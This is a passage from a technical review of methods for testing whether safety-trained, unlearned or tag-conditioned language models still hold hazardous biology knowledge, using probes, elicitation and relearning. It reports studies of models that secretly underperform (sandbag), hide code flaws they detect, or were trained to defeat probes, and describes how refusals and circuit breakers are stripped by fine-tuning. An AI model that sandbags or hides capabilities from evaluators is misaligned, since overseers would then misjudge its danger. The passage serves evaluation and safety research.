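Once refusals are removed, a score well below chance can indicate that the model still holds the knowledge. A model that always ranked the correct option last would score zero, but anyone who noticed could get every question right by choosing the option it ranked last. Chen, Wen and colleagues call this "anti-knowledge" and argue that successful unlearning should leave the correct answer's rank close to random.

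For a four-option exam with n questions, the standard deviation of a guessing model's score is:

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ n)

A score more than two standard deviations below 25% is unlikely to come from guessing. That threshold is about 22.6% for a forced-choice test on all of WMDP-Bio and about 17% for a 120-question exam.

With Chen, Wen and colleagues' full method, the model scored 15.83% in a four-option forced choice. Their percentages imply 120 questions, so the model got 19 right, which is 2.3 standard deviations below the roughly 30 expected from guessing. They then tried to use this below-chance score to find the right answers. Discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three would give 28.07%. Always choosing the option at one fixed rank in the model's ordering, with the best rank picked after seeing the results, gave 30.0%, which was not significantly above chance.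 When they rotated the options so that each answer appeared once in every position, the model scored 27.71%.

The rotation matters because a model that tends to avoid one letter will score below chance if that letter is correct unusually often. Here the rotation removed the deficit, so there is little sign of anti-knowledge. But with 120 questions, a rule would need to score about 33% to be clearly better than guessing, so the test could easily have missed a small amount of recoverable knowledge. Plausible wrong options can also make a model that lacks the knowledge score below chance, and giving a filtered model the same questions would show whether they do.

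### Wrong answers that still help

A wrong answer can still contain something useful to an attacker, so scoring for knowledge and scoring for danger can give different results. Lee and colleagues had three language models check every open-ended WMDP-Bio response for procedures, conditions, quantities, materials or details about a specific agent that could contribute to a biological hazard. They counted a response as actionable if at least one judge flagged it.

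| Model | Actionable, all questions | Actionable, 142 high-hazard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-14B | 45.0% | 88.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Refusal training only | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| RMU | 13.8% | 38.7% |
| NPO | 16.9% | 39.4% |

The high-hazard questions are those whose correct answer at least two judges considered actionable. The RMU model gave about 55 flagged responses to these questions, but only 16 of its responses were correct or refusals, so at least about 39 wrong answers contained details that worried a judge. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have counted them all as successful forgetting.

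The Token Inoculation model did better because it refused so often, not because its answers were safer. It answered only 12.1% of the questions, and the judges flagged 6.9% of all its responses as actionable. If none of the flagged responses were refusals, more than half of its answers were actionable, compared with about 14% for RMU. Anyone who got past the refusals would probably get much more useful answers from the Token Inoculation model than from RMU.

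These figures don't measure how much correct information the models gave away. The judges didn't see the reference answers, so a confident but invented quantity could count as actionable even though it might mislead an attacker. Requiring only one judge out of three to flag an answer also makes false alarms more likely. Experts would need to check which of the flagged details were true to find out how much the wrong answers would help an attacker.

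## Can a model's internal activations show knowledge that its answers hide?

An evaluator who has a model's weights can examine its internal activations as well as its answers. For each token in a question, every layer computes a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. If the model holds an answer but refuses to give it, its hidden states may still differ between right and wrong proposed answers.

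A probe is a small classifier trained to detect that difference. The evaluator gives the model a question followed by a candidate answer, records the hidden state h at the answer's last token, and labels it correct or incorrect. After many examples, logistic regression finds weights w and a constant b that make this probability high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones:

p(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

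Training a probe doesn't change the model's own weights. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a separate probe for every layer, using one correct and one incorrect answer per question, and keeps the layer whose probe does best on a development set. It reports the average probability that this probe gives to correct answers. That average could be high because the probe gives a high probability to almost any answer, so it is safer to compare its probabilities for right and wrong answers to the same question.

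### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by such comparisons. For a question q, they pair every correct answer a with every plausible incorrect answer a′, and apply a scoring method S:

K = (number of pairs where S(q, a) > S(q, a′)) ÷ (number of pairs)

The full definition also averages K over different phrasings of the question, though the experiments used only one phrasing. A K of 1 counts as perfect knowledge.

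A model's K depends on the scoring method. External methods use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, while internal methods can use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than every external method.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores for three of the candidate answers, using Gemma 2 9B:

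| Scoring method | Volvo Buses (correct) | BMW | BMW Group | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | about 0 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 0 of 2 pairs = 0 |
| Probability of judging the answer correct | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1 of 2 pairs = 0.5 |
| Probe | 0.465 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 2 of 2 pairs = 1 |

In the second row, the tie with BMW Group doesn't count as a correct ranking. In the third, the probe gives the right answer a less than 50% chance of being correct, but K is still 1 because both wrong answers score lower. The complete set had two correct answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. On that set the three methods gave K values of 3/8, 5/8 and 1.

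### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

The study covered three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B) and about 1,700 test questions for each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these types of question because the answers are specific and hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them for correctness, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions.

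The probe gave a higher average K than the best external method in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The gap averaged 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. Across models, it ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong answer, even though the model gave it a probability below 1% and none of the 1,000 samples was correct. "Volvo Buses" never appeared among Gemma's samples either.

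Nobody had trained these models to withhold anything, so an ordinary unfiltered model can have a gap between its probe score and its answers. Finding the same gap in a tag-conditioned model wouldn't prove that the tag caused it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a follow-up with three of the same authors. They separate facts a model never encoded from facts it encoded but fails to recall. They report that frontier models encode nearly all the facts they tested, and that many errors are failures of recall.

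### Is a probe necessary?

Some apparently hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964, meaning that a random valid conclusion outscored a random invalid one 96.4% of the time. Simply subtracting the model's logit for "no" from its logit for "yes" gave an AUC of 0.887. This difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always favored "yes" over "no". Moving the cutoff from zero to a single fitted value raised accuracy to 81.0%. In an eight-billion-parameter model,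 the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the logit difference's.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. This objection to *Inside-Out* is weaker than it sounds, because K measures only how answers rank, and changing a cutoff doesn't affect that. One of the external methods in *Inside-Out* also compared the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", which is nearly the same test, and the probe still did better. The two studies may disagree about the size of the gap because one tested logic and the other factual recall. Still, an evaluator with access to token probabilities should try them first, for instance by cloze scoring, and credit the probe only with what it adds to them.

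### Did the probe learn the answer from its own training?

The main objection to probes is that a high score may come from the probe's training data. If one training question asks who Ann married and the answer is Bob, the probe may learn enough to answer a test question about Bob's wife. The probe could also learn a surface cue. On WMDP-Bio, a probe that learned only to prefer long answers would do much better than chance.

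A control task checks whether the probe is just memorising. The evaluator assigns the labels at random and trains the same probe again. If it does nearly as well, its score reflects its capacity to memorise. Villuri and colleagues credit Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work with showing the need for such controls. But this control can't rule out that the probe relies on a surface cue such as length, because random labels also break the link between length and correctness.

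Splitting the data by entity or fact keeps the probe from learning the test answers. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that appeared in the test set, and for questions about marriages they made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) goes further, using an artificial grammar from which fine-tuning deletes some rules. The probe trains only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, and the test replaces one of those rules with a deleted one, so the probe can't score well by learning the deleted rules from its training data.

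A split doesn't remove surface cues either, because the longest option is just as easy to find in a new question. Villuri and colleagues measured such cues by giving the model only the conclusion, without the premises. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of the signal didn't depend on the logic. When conclusions were made false by negation, the conclusion alone gave an AUC of 0.933. When they were made false by swapping the roles and keeping the same words, the conclusion alone gave only 0.592, compared with 0.915 for the full input.

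Cues in the text were even stronger when models wrote their own conclusions. In a four-billion-parameter model, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to identify without a probe.

The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, so they probably contain fewer cues of this kind. The probe's correct training examples were the models' own top answers, so it could have learned to prefer likely answers. That probably doesn't explain its results on answers the models never wrote, because a probe with that preference would have ranked them low. A comparison with a classifier that reads only the question and answer would still be useful.

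Rewording can also lower a probe's score. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that the internal signals separating true statements from false ones weaken after superficial changes to the text, across several probing methods and model families. A low score on reworded questions may therefore reflect the new wording rather than missing knowledge.

For a tag-conditioned model, the best control is to repeat the whole procedure on a filtered model, with the same questions, splits and choice of layers. The evaluator has to train a new probe for the filtered model, because separately trained models encode information differently in their activations. The filtered model's score is the baseline, since it reflects what a probe can find without the removed text. Only a higher score on the tag-conditioned model is evidence of withheld knowledge.

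### Recognising a topic is not knowing the answer

Lee and colleagues examined the hidden states of their tag-conditioned Qwen model but didn't probe them for correct answers. They took the hidden state just before the model's response to each WMDP-Bio and MMLU virology question, without the tag, and plotted these states along the two directions in which they varied most. The main direction ran almost exactly from the average state for the benign virology questions to the average state for the hazardous WMDP-Bio questions. The two groups overlapped, with 43% of the virology questions inside the region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions.

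The plot can't establish their claim that the model bases its refusals on the answers it would give, because it contains only questions, without candidate answers. A model can represent a question as hazardous without holding the answer, just as a person can recognise written Hungarian without being able to read it. The model trained only to refuse had almost the same main direction. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could also tell text on the removed subject from other text, so a filtered model might well produce a similar plot.

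Another of their analyses has the same limit. They applied the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state, a technique called the logit lens, with and without the tag. Adding the tag lowered the logit for "Sorry" by 5.5 and raised the logit for "virus" by 2.5. In a version pretrained without marking, the tag still suppressed refusal words but didn't raise the logit for "virus". This suggests that marking connects the tag to virology, but a higher logit for "virus" doesn't show that the model can answer questions about viruses.

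### Probing models that withhold answers

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026), a single-author preprint, comes closest to testing a tag-conditioned model. One of the models it tests is a password-locked version of Gemma 2 9B, which other researchers had trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, which works like a tag.

Dingeto's probe uses multiple-choice questions. It takes the hidden state at the end of each option and finds the average difference between correct and incorrect options. On a new question, it picks the option whose hidden state lies furthest in that direction. Without the password, the probe picked the correct option on 93% of the questions where the model was withholding an answer. Its accuracy was 90% on a circuit-broken model, but only about 30% on questions whose answers the models had not learned.

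These percentages don't estimate how much of the exam a model knows. A question counted as hidden only if the original model had answered it correctly with the options in all four rotated orders. That rule excludes lucky guesses, but it may favour questions whose wording contains clues, and those clues would help the probe too. Dingeto did not include a filtered model, which could have shown how much the clues contributed.

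Probing unlearned models has given conflicting results. After Dingeto applied RMU, the probe's accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for unknown questions. Dingeto treats this as evidence of erasure, but acknowledges that the probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had. Unlearning only cybersecurity also reduced the probe's accuracy on biology, from 91% to 68%. An earlier study, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), probed a Llama 2 model altered to forget Harry Potter. On easy questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately as they did in the original model.

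Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, report that simple probes can miss information that remains in a model after RMU. They trained a copy of the model's output layer on part of the forget set to write answers directly from an earlier layer's hidden states, then tested it on the rest. It recovered substantial information from RMU models that had seemed, when tested with linear probes, to have forgotten it. One possible reason they give is that a change in the hidden state that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so information stored in that direction doesn't affect the answer.

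However, the decoder can learn far more from its own training data than a linear probe can. For Llama 2 7B, it has about 131 million adjustable weights, while a linear probe has about 4,000. If several questions concern the same author or news story, the decoder may learn facts related to the held-out questions from the ones it trains on. Training the same decoder on activations from a model that never had the data would show how well it can answer from its own training alone.

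### What would count as evidence

None of these studies compares probes of a tag-conditioned model with probes of a filtered model. A good comparison would train each model's probe on harmless questions that both models answer well, then test it on flagged content without the tag. That way, the probes could not learn the flagged facts during training. Dingeto's results suggest that this is feasible, because a direction found on one question set lost only one to five percentage points of accuracy on another.

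Suppose the probe picks the right option on 70% of the WMDP-Bio Robust questions for the unfiltered baseline, 35% for the filtered model and 65% for the tag-conditioned model. With 868 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance couldn't explain the 30-point difference between the filtered and tag-conditioned models. That difference would be strong evidence that the tag-conditioned model has latent knowledge, provided the models were otherwise closely matched. If the filtered model also scored 65%, the result would show only that the probe could find the answers in a model that wasn't trained on the flagged content.

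Even a clear success would show only that the probe can recognize the right answer among candidates the evaluator supplies. Someone without a list that includes the right answer couldn't use the probe to find it.

If the tag-conditioned model also scored 35%, the evaluator should repeat the test with the tag. A probe reads the activations for one prompt, and a model may store an answer in its weights but retrieve it only when the tag is present. The password-locked model apparently retrieved its answers without the password, but it began as an ordinary model that had learned them without a password. A model trained on the facts only in tagged text might behave differently.

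Low probe scores with and without the tag would still not prove that the knowledge was missing. The answer might take a form that a linear probe can't read, or a developer might have trained the model to defeat the probe. Dingeto trained a model this way, and its probe score fell to the level for questions whose answers it didn't know, although it could still answer when given its trigger.

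## How much can an evaluator draw out without teaching the model anything new?

A probe can show that a model's activations separate right answers from wrong ones. Elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can, is a more direct way to establish latent knowledge. Methods range from adding a tag to the prompt to retraining the model, and retraining is more likely to teach the model something new.

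### Why the best attempt is not an upper bound

The strongest elicitation result is a lower bound on what an evaluator could extract, not an upper bound. Let M be the highest score that someone with a given kind of access and a given budget could get from the model without supplying the answers. If an evaluator tries several methods within those limits and the best one scores s, then s ≤ M, apart from luck. The model therefore holds at least that much of the knowledge, but s is a good estimate of M only if the methods were strong.

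An evaluator who stops fine-tuning too early can greatly underestimate what a model knows. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to look for flaws in computer code but not report the hard ones, which a weaker model would miss. Its hidden reasoning named the hard flaws about as often as the original model's did, but its replies never reported them. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat. After 64 training steps it reported 3.3% of the hard flaws. It never reported more than 14% in the first 384 steps, but at 512 steps it reported 40%.

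Luck can also make the best attempt look too good. If a model guesses on all 868 WMDP-Bio Robust questions and an evaluator makes 20 independent attempts to elicit knowledge, the best attempt will score about 27.7% on average. The evaluator can avoid this by using half the questions to choose the best method and reporting that method's score on the other half.

### Models with a password

To find out when elicitation fails, researchers need a model that is known to have the ability it hides. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the prompt contains a password, and a much weaker one otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, and compared the result with the model's score when given the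 password.

Password-locked models are the closest controlled analogue of tag-conditioned models. The main difference is that a password-locked model gives poor answers without its password, whereas a model trained with Lee and colleagues' Token Inoculation refuses without its tag. Most password-locked models also hide skills, such as programming, rather than facts.

### Supplying the tag

An evaluator who has the tag should try it first. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) likewise notes that an evaluator who knows the password doesn't need any other method.

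But the tag has to go in the right place. Lee and colleagues tested their chat-format Qwen2.5-14B model on WMDP-Bio with the tag in different positions:

| Position of the tag | Accuracy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 10.1% | 86.3% |
| Start of the model's reply | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| In the user's question | 8.2% | 88.8% |
| In the user's question, split into five ordinary tokens | 2.3% | 97.3% |

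Typing the tag into the question made the model refuse slightly more often, probably because fine-tuning always put the tag directly before an answer, so the model never learned to treat a tag in the question as permission to answer. An evaluator who tried only this might conclude that the tag didn't work or that the model had no knowledge to release. The last row shows what happens when the evaluator's software doesn't recognise the tag as a single token.

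The mistake had a stranger effect on Llama 3.1-8B, which refused 99.9% of the hazardous questions but also 99.2% of general questions from outside science and mathematics when the tag was in the question. An evaluator who tried a few harmless questions would have noticed that something was wrong.

An evaluator can't combine these refusal rates with the earlier 17.9% accuracy, because that figure comes from a prompt without the chat format. Combining them would imply that the model got 17.9% of the questions right while answering only 13.7%.

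The tag can teach the model almost no facts, but it might help draw out knowledge for reasons unrelated to its meaning. For example, a reply that begins with an unusual token may be less likely to continue as a refusal. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that writing the beginning of a locked model's reply partly recovers the hidden ability, even without the password.

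Putting a neutral token in the same position would show how much of the effect is specific to the tag. If the neutral token worked just as well, the answers would still be evidence of knowledge, since neither token supplies them, but the tag would restrict access much less than the developer intended. The evaluator should also test a filtered model that has learned to answer harmless questions with the tag and refuse without it. Its score with the tag shows how well a model can do through guessing, clues and general biology once it stops refusing.

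### Worked examples in the prompt

An evaluator can leave out the tag and put example questions with correct answers in the prompt before the real question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their Deep Ignorance models 16 such examples, none of them from the test. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered baseline but above the circuit-broken models, the same misleading order as without the examples. On adversarial prompts found by automated search, the filtered models did worse on average than the circuit-broken ones. Comparing models on only one kind of prompt is therefore risky.

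Worked examples can teach the model the format of the test, or that it should answer and not refuse, but they can also reveal more than the evaluator intends. In Finke and colleagues' experiment, one worked example raised the share of hard flaws that a password-locked model reported from 0.7% to 13.7%. The same procedure raised the weaker model's score from 7.8% to 28.1%, even though that model had shown little ability to find these flaws, so the locked model's gain may not reflect hidden ability.

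The worked example came from the same set of hard flaws as the questions, and more than half the hard flaws in the full dataset are of one type. Two flaws picked at random from that dataset would be of the same type about 35% of the time. So a model could improve considerably just by looking for the kind of flaw in the example. The evaluator can measure this effect for a tag-conditioned model by giving the same examples to the filtered model. Examples from a harmless subject are a useful second check, because they can teach the format without revealing any flagged facts.

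The choice of comparison model matters. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which secretly underperformed, and another team tried to find those two. The second team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. One of the underperforming models improved less than two harmless ones. Different harmless models also responded to different prompts, so comparing every model with one trusted reference model misled the team. A filtered model is a better control if it shares the tag-conditioned model's size, training and data apart from the flagged content.

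### Changing the activations

Someone with the weights can also change a model's activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) compares activations recorded with and without the password, using about 40 pairs. The paper tests the method on questions that weren't used to fit the intervention, and reports that the method reaches the limit of its robustness on password-locked models with added circuit breaking. But an evaluator who can record activations with the password could use the password instead of this method.

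The interventions on attention heads avoid this problem. They don't need the password because they compare a locked model's normal activity with its activity when the researchers supply the start of its reply.

Fitting an intervention uses correct answers, so it can teach the model how to take the test. That may be why O'Brien and colleagues' activation attack raised the filtered models' scores only on multiple-choice questions. If an evaluator had tried the attack only on a tag-conditioned model, and only with multiple choice, they might have mistaken the whole gain for withheld knowledge.

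### Removing refusals

If a model withholds answers by refusing, the evaluator can train a copy of it not to refuse. Developers often call this kind of model "helpful-only" and use it to test for dangerous capabilities, because an ordinary chat model's refusals would hide what it can do.

A helpful-only variant can score higher without knowing more. If such a variant of Lee and colleagues' chat-format Qwen model guessed on every question the model now refuses and gave the same answers to the rest, accuracy without the tag would rise from 10.1% to about 32%. The right control is a filtered model given the same refusal training and then the same training to stop refusing. The examples used to discourage refusals should come from other subjects, because flagged questions with correct answers would teach some of the material under test.

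A low score from a helpful-only variant isn't good evidence of ignorance either. Taylor and colleagues found that training models not to refuse did not improve the ones that were secretly underperforming. Those models had learned to imitate weaker models, so they hid their ability by giving wrong answers. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training only against explicit refusals could teach a model to underperform quietly. A helpful-only variant is therefore most useful when most of the missing answers were refusals, and much less useful for a model like the one RMU produced, which nearly always answered wrongly.

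### Training on unrelated text

Further training can weaken a safeguard even if the new text has nothing to do with the hidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using the same settings as in their attacks with biothreat papers. The circuit-broken models quickly lost their protection and scored higher on the hazardous questions, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

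This is some of the clearest evidence that suppression leaves knowledge in place. Most of what the circuit-broken models gained must already have been in their weights. Some Wikipedia articles cover biology and could have taught the models a few answers, but the filtered models would have learned those answers too, and they gained nothing. Evaluators can also run this test without handling hazardous text.

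Unrelated training doesn't unlock every model, though. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a password-locked model on a subject outside the lock wasn't very effective, because the locked behaviour had spread to new subjects. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, training a broadly underperforming model on one task improved its performance on others, but the method didn't help find a model that underperformed selectively. A tag-conditioned model is likely to be selective, since its developer wants it to withhold answers only on flagged subjects. So if WikiText training produces no gain, the evaluator should try stronger methods before concluding that the knowledge is missing.

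### Training on a few correct answers

A stronger method is to train the model on correct solutions to tasks it seems unable to do. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and explaining mistakes in code by training on a single example many times. MMLU questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

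Unlocking also spread between subjects. After 512 examples from one part of a locked dataset, models usually did about as well on the other parts as they did after examples from the whole dataset, although this varied by subject on MMLU. This happened even when each part had its own password. Examples from a harmless part of biology might therefore release some hazardous answers, if the model withholds both kinds.

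Greenblatt and colleagues locked most of these models after the models had learned their abilities. They also trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers, and included the password from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples as unlocking similar models locked only after learning the task, but still not very many. This is probably the best evidence about models that learn something only in the presence of a tag, but it comes from a toy task, and learning to apply 32 functions is quite different from learning thousands of facts about viruses.

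Elicitation is less reliable when the examples are poor. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama but often fell far below their own performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore question how much can be concluded from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which elicited hazardous capabilities by fine-tuning on answers from an earlier Claude.

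They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing the model any. It often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model rarely found a correct solution to reward. A model that refused every question would also produce no correct answers to reward. Finke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues that trained password-locked models on a weak model's solutions, then used reinforcement learning with rewards assigned by the weak model. This recovered almost all of the locked models' hidden performance, though they had not been trained to resist elicitation.

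The risk of teaching is also greater here. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, a single correct demonstration elicited full performance from both underperforming models, but two harmless models also gained 10 percentage points, each on a different test. The most extreme case was noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), where the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could learn one winning sequence from the demonstration and repeat it. Most models reached nearly 100%, whether or not they had been withholding ability.

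On one task, an underperforming model gained about 35 percentage points from a demonstration but only 13 from its password. The password may not have brought out everything the model could do, or the demonstration may have taught it something new. These scores alone can't separate the two explanations. The team also kept the training stage with the biggest improvement on the test, which would tend to exaggerate the gain.

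### Training on some facts and testing others

Correct answers are less likely to contaminate the result if learning them doesn't help with the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a test around this idea. They define removal using facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the correct answer and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the information is gone when:

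I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In other words, the weights after unlearning would look no different, apart from random variation in training, if the true date had been 1949. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, and split them into a training set T and a test set V.
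2. Apply unlearning to both sets.
3. Retrain the model on T.
4. Test it on V.

Retraining on T can undo a general tendency to withhold this kind of fact, but it shouldn't teach the model the facts in V. If the model now answers questions from V, it must have kept those facts.

Each of their datasets had five groups of 157 questions. They trained on four groups (628 questions) and tested on the fifth, and did this twice with different test groups. The datasets included questions on the dates of twentieth-century events, questions on MMLU topics, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed, because some of the originals rely on the same information.

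The experiments covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models, once retrained, reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This result applies to unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

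To check that T didn't reveal V, Deeb and Roger used random birth years for invented people. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on V after retraining on T, compared with 25% for guessing. Their main experiments tried six learning rates and measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data. If they searched as widely in this check, picking the best result could account for much of the six-point gain over guessing.

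The birth years also gave a different result from the pretrained facts. The researchers taught the model these years by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, and the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to unlearn. Testing a safeguard on invented facts planted in a finished model is convenient, but it may make the safeguard look better than it is.

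Hiding facts one by one should be harder to undo than hiding a whole subject. Deeb and Roger tested this by making a model hide some people's birth years while still giving other people's. Its accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. They acknowledge that this retraining method might fail if a model hid each fact in a separate part of its network. It also can't easily test a skill such as programming, because a skill is hard to divide into unrelated pieces.

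Later elicitation work often separates training questions from test questions in a similar way, as Reisizadeh and colleagues did with their decoder. For a tag-conditioned model, the evaluator could draw both T and V from documents that carried the tag, retrain the model on T without the tag, and test it on V. Nobody seems to have done this and compared the result with a filtered model. Running the same procedure on the filtered model would show whether T gave away any answers, a serious concern in virology because knowing one fact often helps in working out another. Fine-tuning directly on the flagged papers, without holding out the test facts, raises the further problem of how quickly a model can relearn them.

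### The recovered share

Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the original model's, with both measured after retraining. It doesn't subtract what a model could score without the knowledge. If the original model scores 80% on a four-option test, a model that only guesses has a recovery rate of 31%.

An evaluator with a filtered model can correct for this:

recovered share = (after − filtered) ÷ (unfiltered − filtered)

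"After" is the tag-conditioned model's score after elicitation. The other two scores come from the filtered model and the unfiltered baseline after the same procedure. A share of 0 means the tag-conditioned model did no better than the filtered model, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the baseline.

Finke and colleagues' results show why all three models need the same procedure. They had no filtered model, but their weaker model can stand in for one here. These are the shares of hard flaws each model reported:

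| Model | Before training | After 64 steps of unrelated chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (in place of a filtered model) | 7.8% | 9.2% |
| Password-locked model | 0.7% | 31.4% |
| Original model, without the lock | 71.2% | 32.0% |

After training, the recovered share is (31.4 − 9.2) ÷ (32.0 − 9.2), or about 97%. If the evaluator had trained only the locked model and used the other two models' original scores, the share would have been (31.4 − 7.8) ÷ (71.2 − 7.8), or about 37%. That figure would understate how much of the lock the training removed, because the training also damaged the ability itself. The score of the model that had never been locked fell from 71.2 to 32.0. The 97% is imprecise because the test had only 51 hard flaws, so sampling error alone could change it by 20 or 30 percentage points.

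The formula can also give meaningless results. Finke and colleagues trained the same models for just two steps on the weaker model's answers to questions about hard flaws. Afterwards the password-locked model reported 61.4% of the flaws, the original model 23.5% and the weaker model 11.1%. The recovered share would be about 406%, because the training had hurt the original model so much that its score was no longer a useful measure of what the locked model could do. Evaluators should therefore report the three scores next to the share, and prefer procedures that leave the unfiltered baseline's score nearly unchanged.

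## Does fast relearning show that the knowledge was there?

Someone who spoke French as a child and has forgotten it will usually relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. Similarly, if a tag-conditioned model stored the contents of its flagged documents, it should need less training to recover them than a filtered model needs to learn them. An evaluator can fine-tune both models on flagged text without the tag and see which one improves faster.

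To measure the speed, researchers often take the unfiltered baseline's loss on held-out text about the subject as a target, and count the tokens of fine-tuning a model needs to reach it. Glarou and Jaggi then divide this count by the count for a filtered model of the same size:

relearning ratio = tokens the model needs ÷ tokens the filtered model needs

A ratio well below 1 would suggest that the model already held some of the knowledge. A ratio of 1 or more wouldn't show that it held none, and some recent results are strong evidence against that inference.

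Relearning results are hard to interpret partly because most people who measure relearning are studying tamper resistance, not whether the model still holds the knowledge. Tamper resistance is how much data and computation an attacker would need to restore an unwanted ability to a published model. A safeguard can increase the amount needed without removing any knowledge.

### The Deep Ignorance attack

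O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WMDP's biology forget corpus, which contains 24,453 documents. Two passes through the corpus covered 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They attacked each model four times, twice by training all its weights and twice by training a small set of add-on weights. No attack in the related papers they compared used as many steps or as many different examples.

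The filtered models learned slowly and never reached the baseline's original score. The circuit-broken models lost their protection much sooner. The paper reports that filtering outperformed safeguards added after pretraining by more than a factor of ten. On the Robust multiple-choice questions, the circuit-broken models started below the filtered ones but finished above them.

This fits the argument from relearning, because the circuit-broken models had trained on the flagged documents and recovered faster than the filtered models, which mostly hadn't. However, much of that recovery may not have been relearning, since training on unrelated Wikipedia text also removed the circuit-broken models' protection. The experiment gives no relearning ratio, because the filtered models never reached the target.

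### The choice of filtered model

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, until each one predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered baseline. They summarise the result by saying that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the figure depends heavily on the kind of filtering. These are the relearning ratios that their results imply for a model unlearned with RMU:

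| Filtered model used for comparison | Relearning ratio of the RMU model |
|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced with a placeholder | about 0.08 |
| Medical tokens visible, but not trained on | about 0.33 |
| Whole medical documents removed | about 0.67 |

The unlearned model needed over nine-tenths less fine-tuning in the first comparison but only a third less in the last, even though it had learned from medical text before the unlearning.

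Some of this variation probably comes from how much medical knowledge the filtered models lacked. A document filter leaves in medical passages in mostly non-medical documents, so its model has less to learn. The placeholder hides medical words wherever they occur, so that model may have to learn the vocabulary as well as the facts. A fair test of a tag-conditioned model needs a filtered model whose training data lacks exactly the text the tag marked. With Lee and colleagues' method, that would mean removing single sentences. If the filter removed much more, the tag-conditioned model would seem to have retained more than it did.

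### Suppression throughout pretraining

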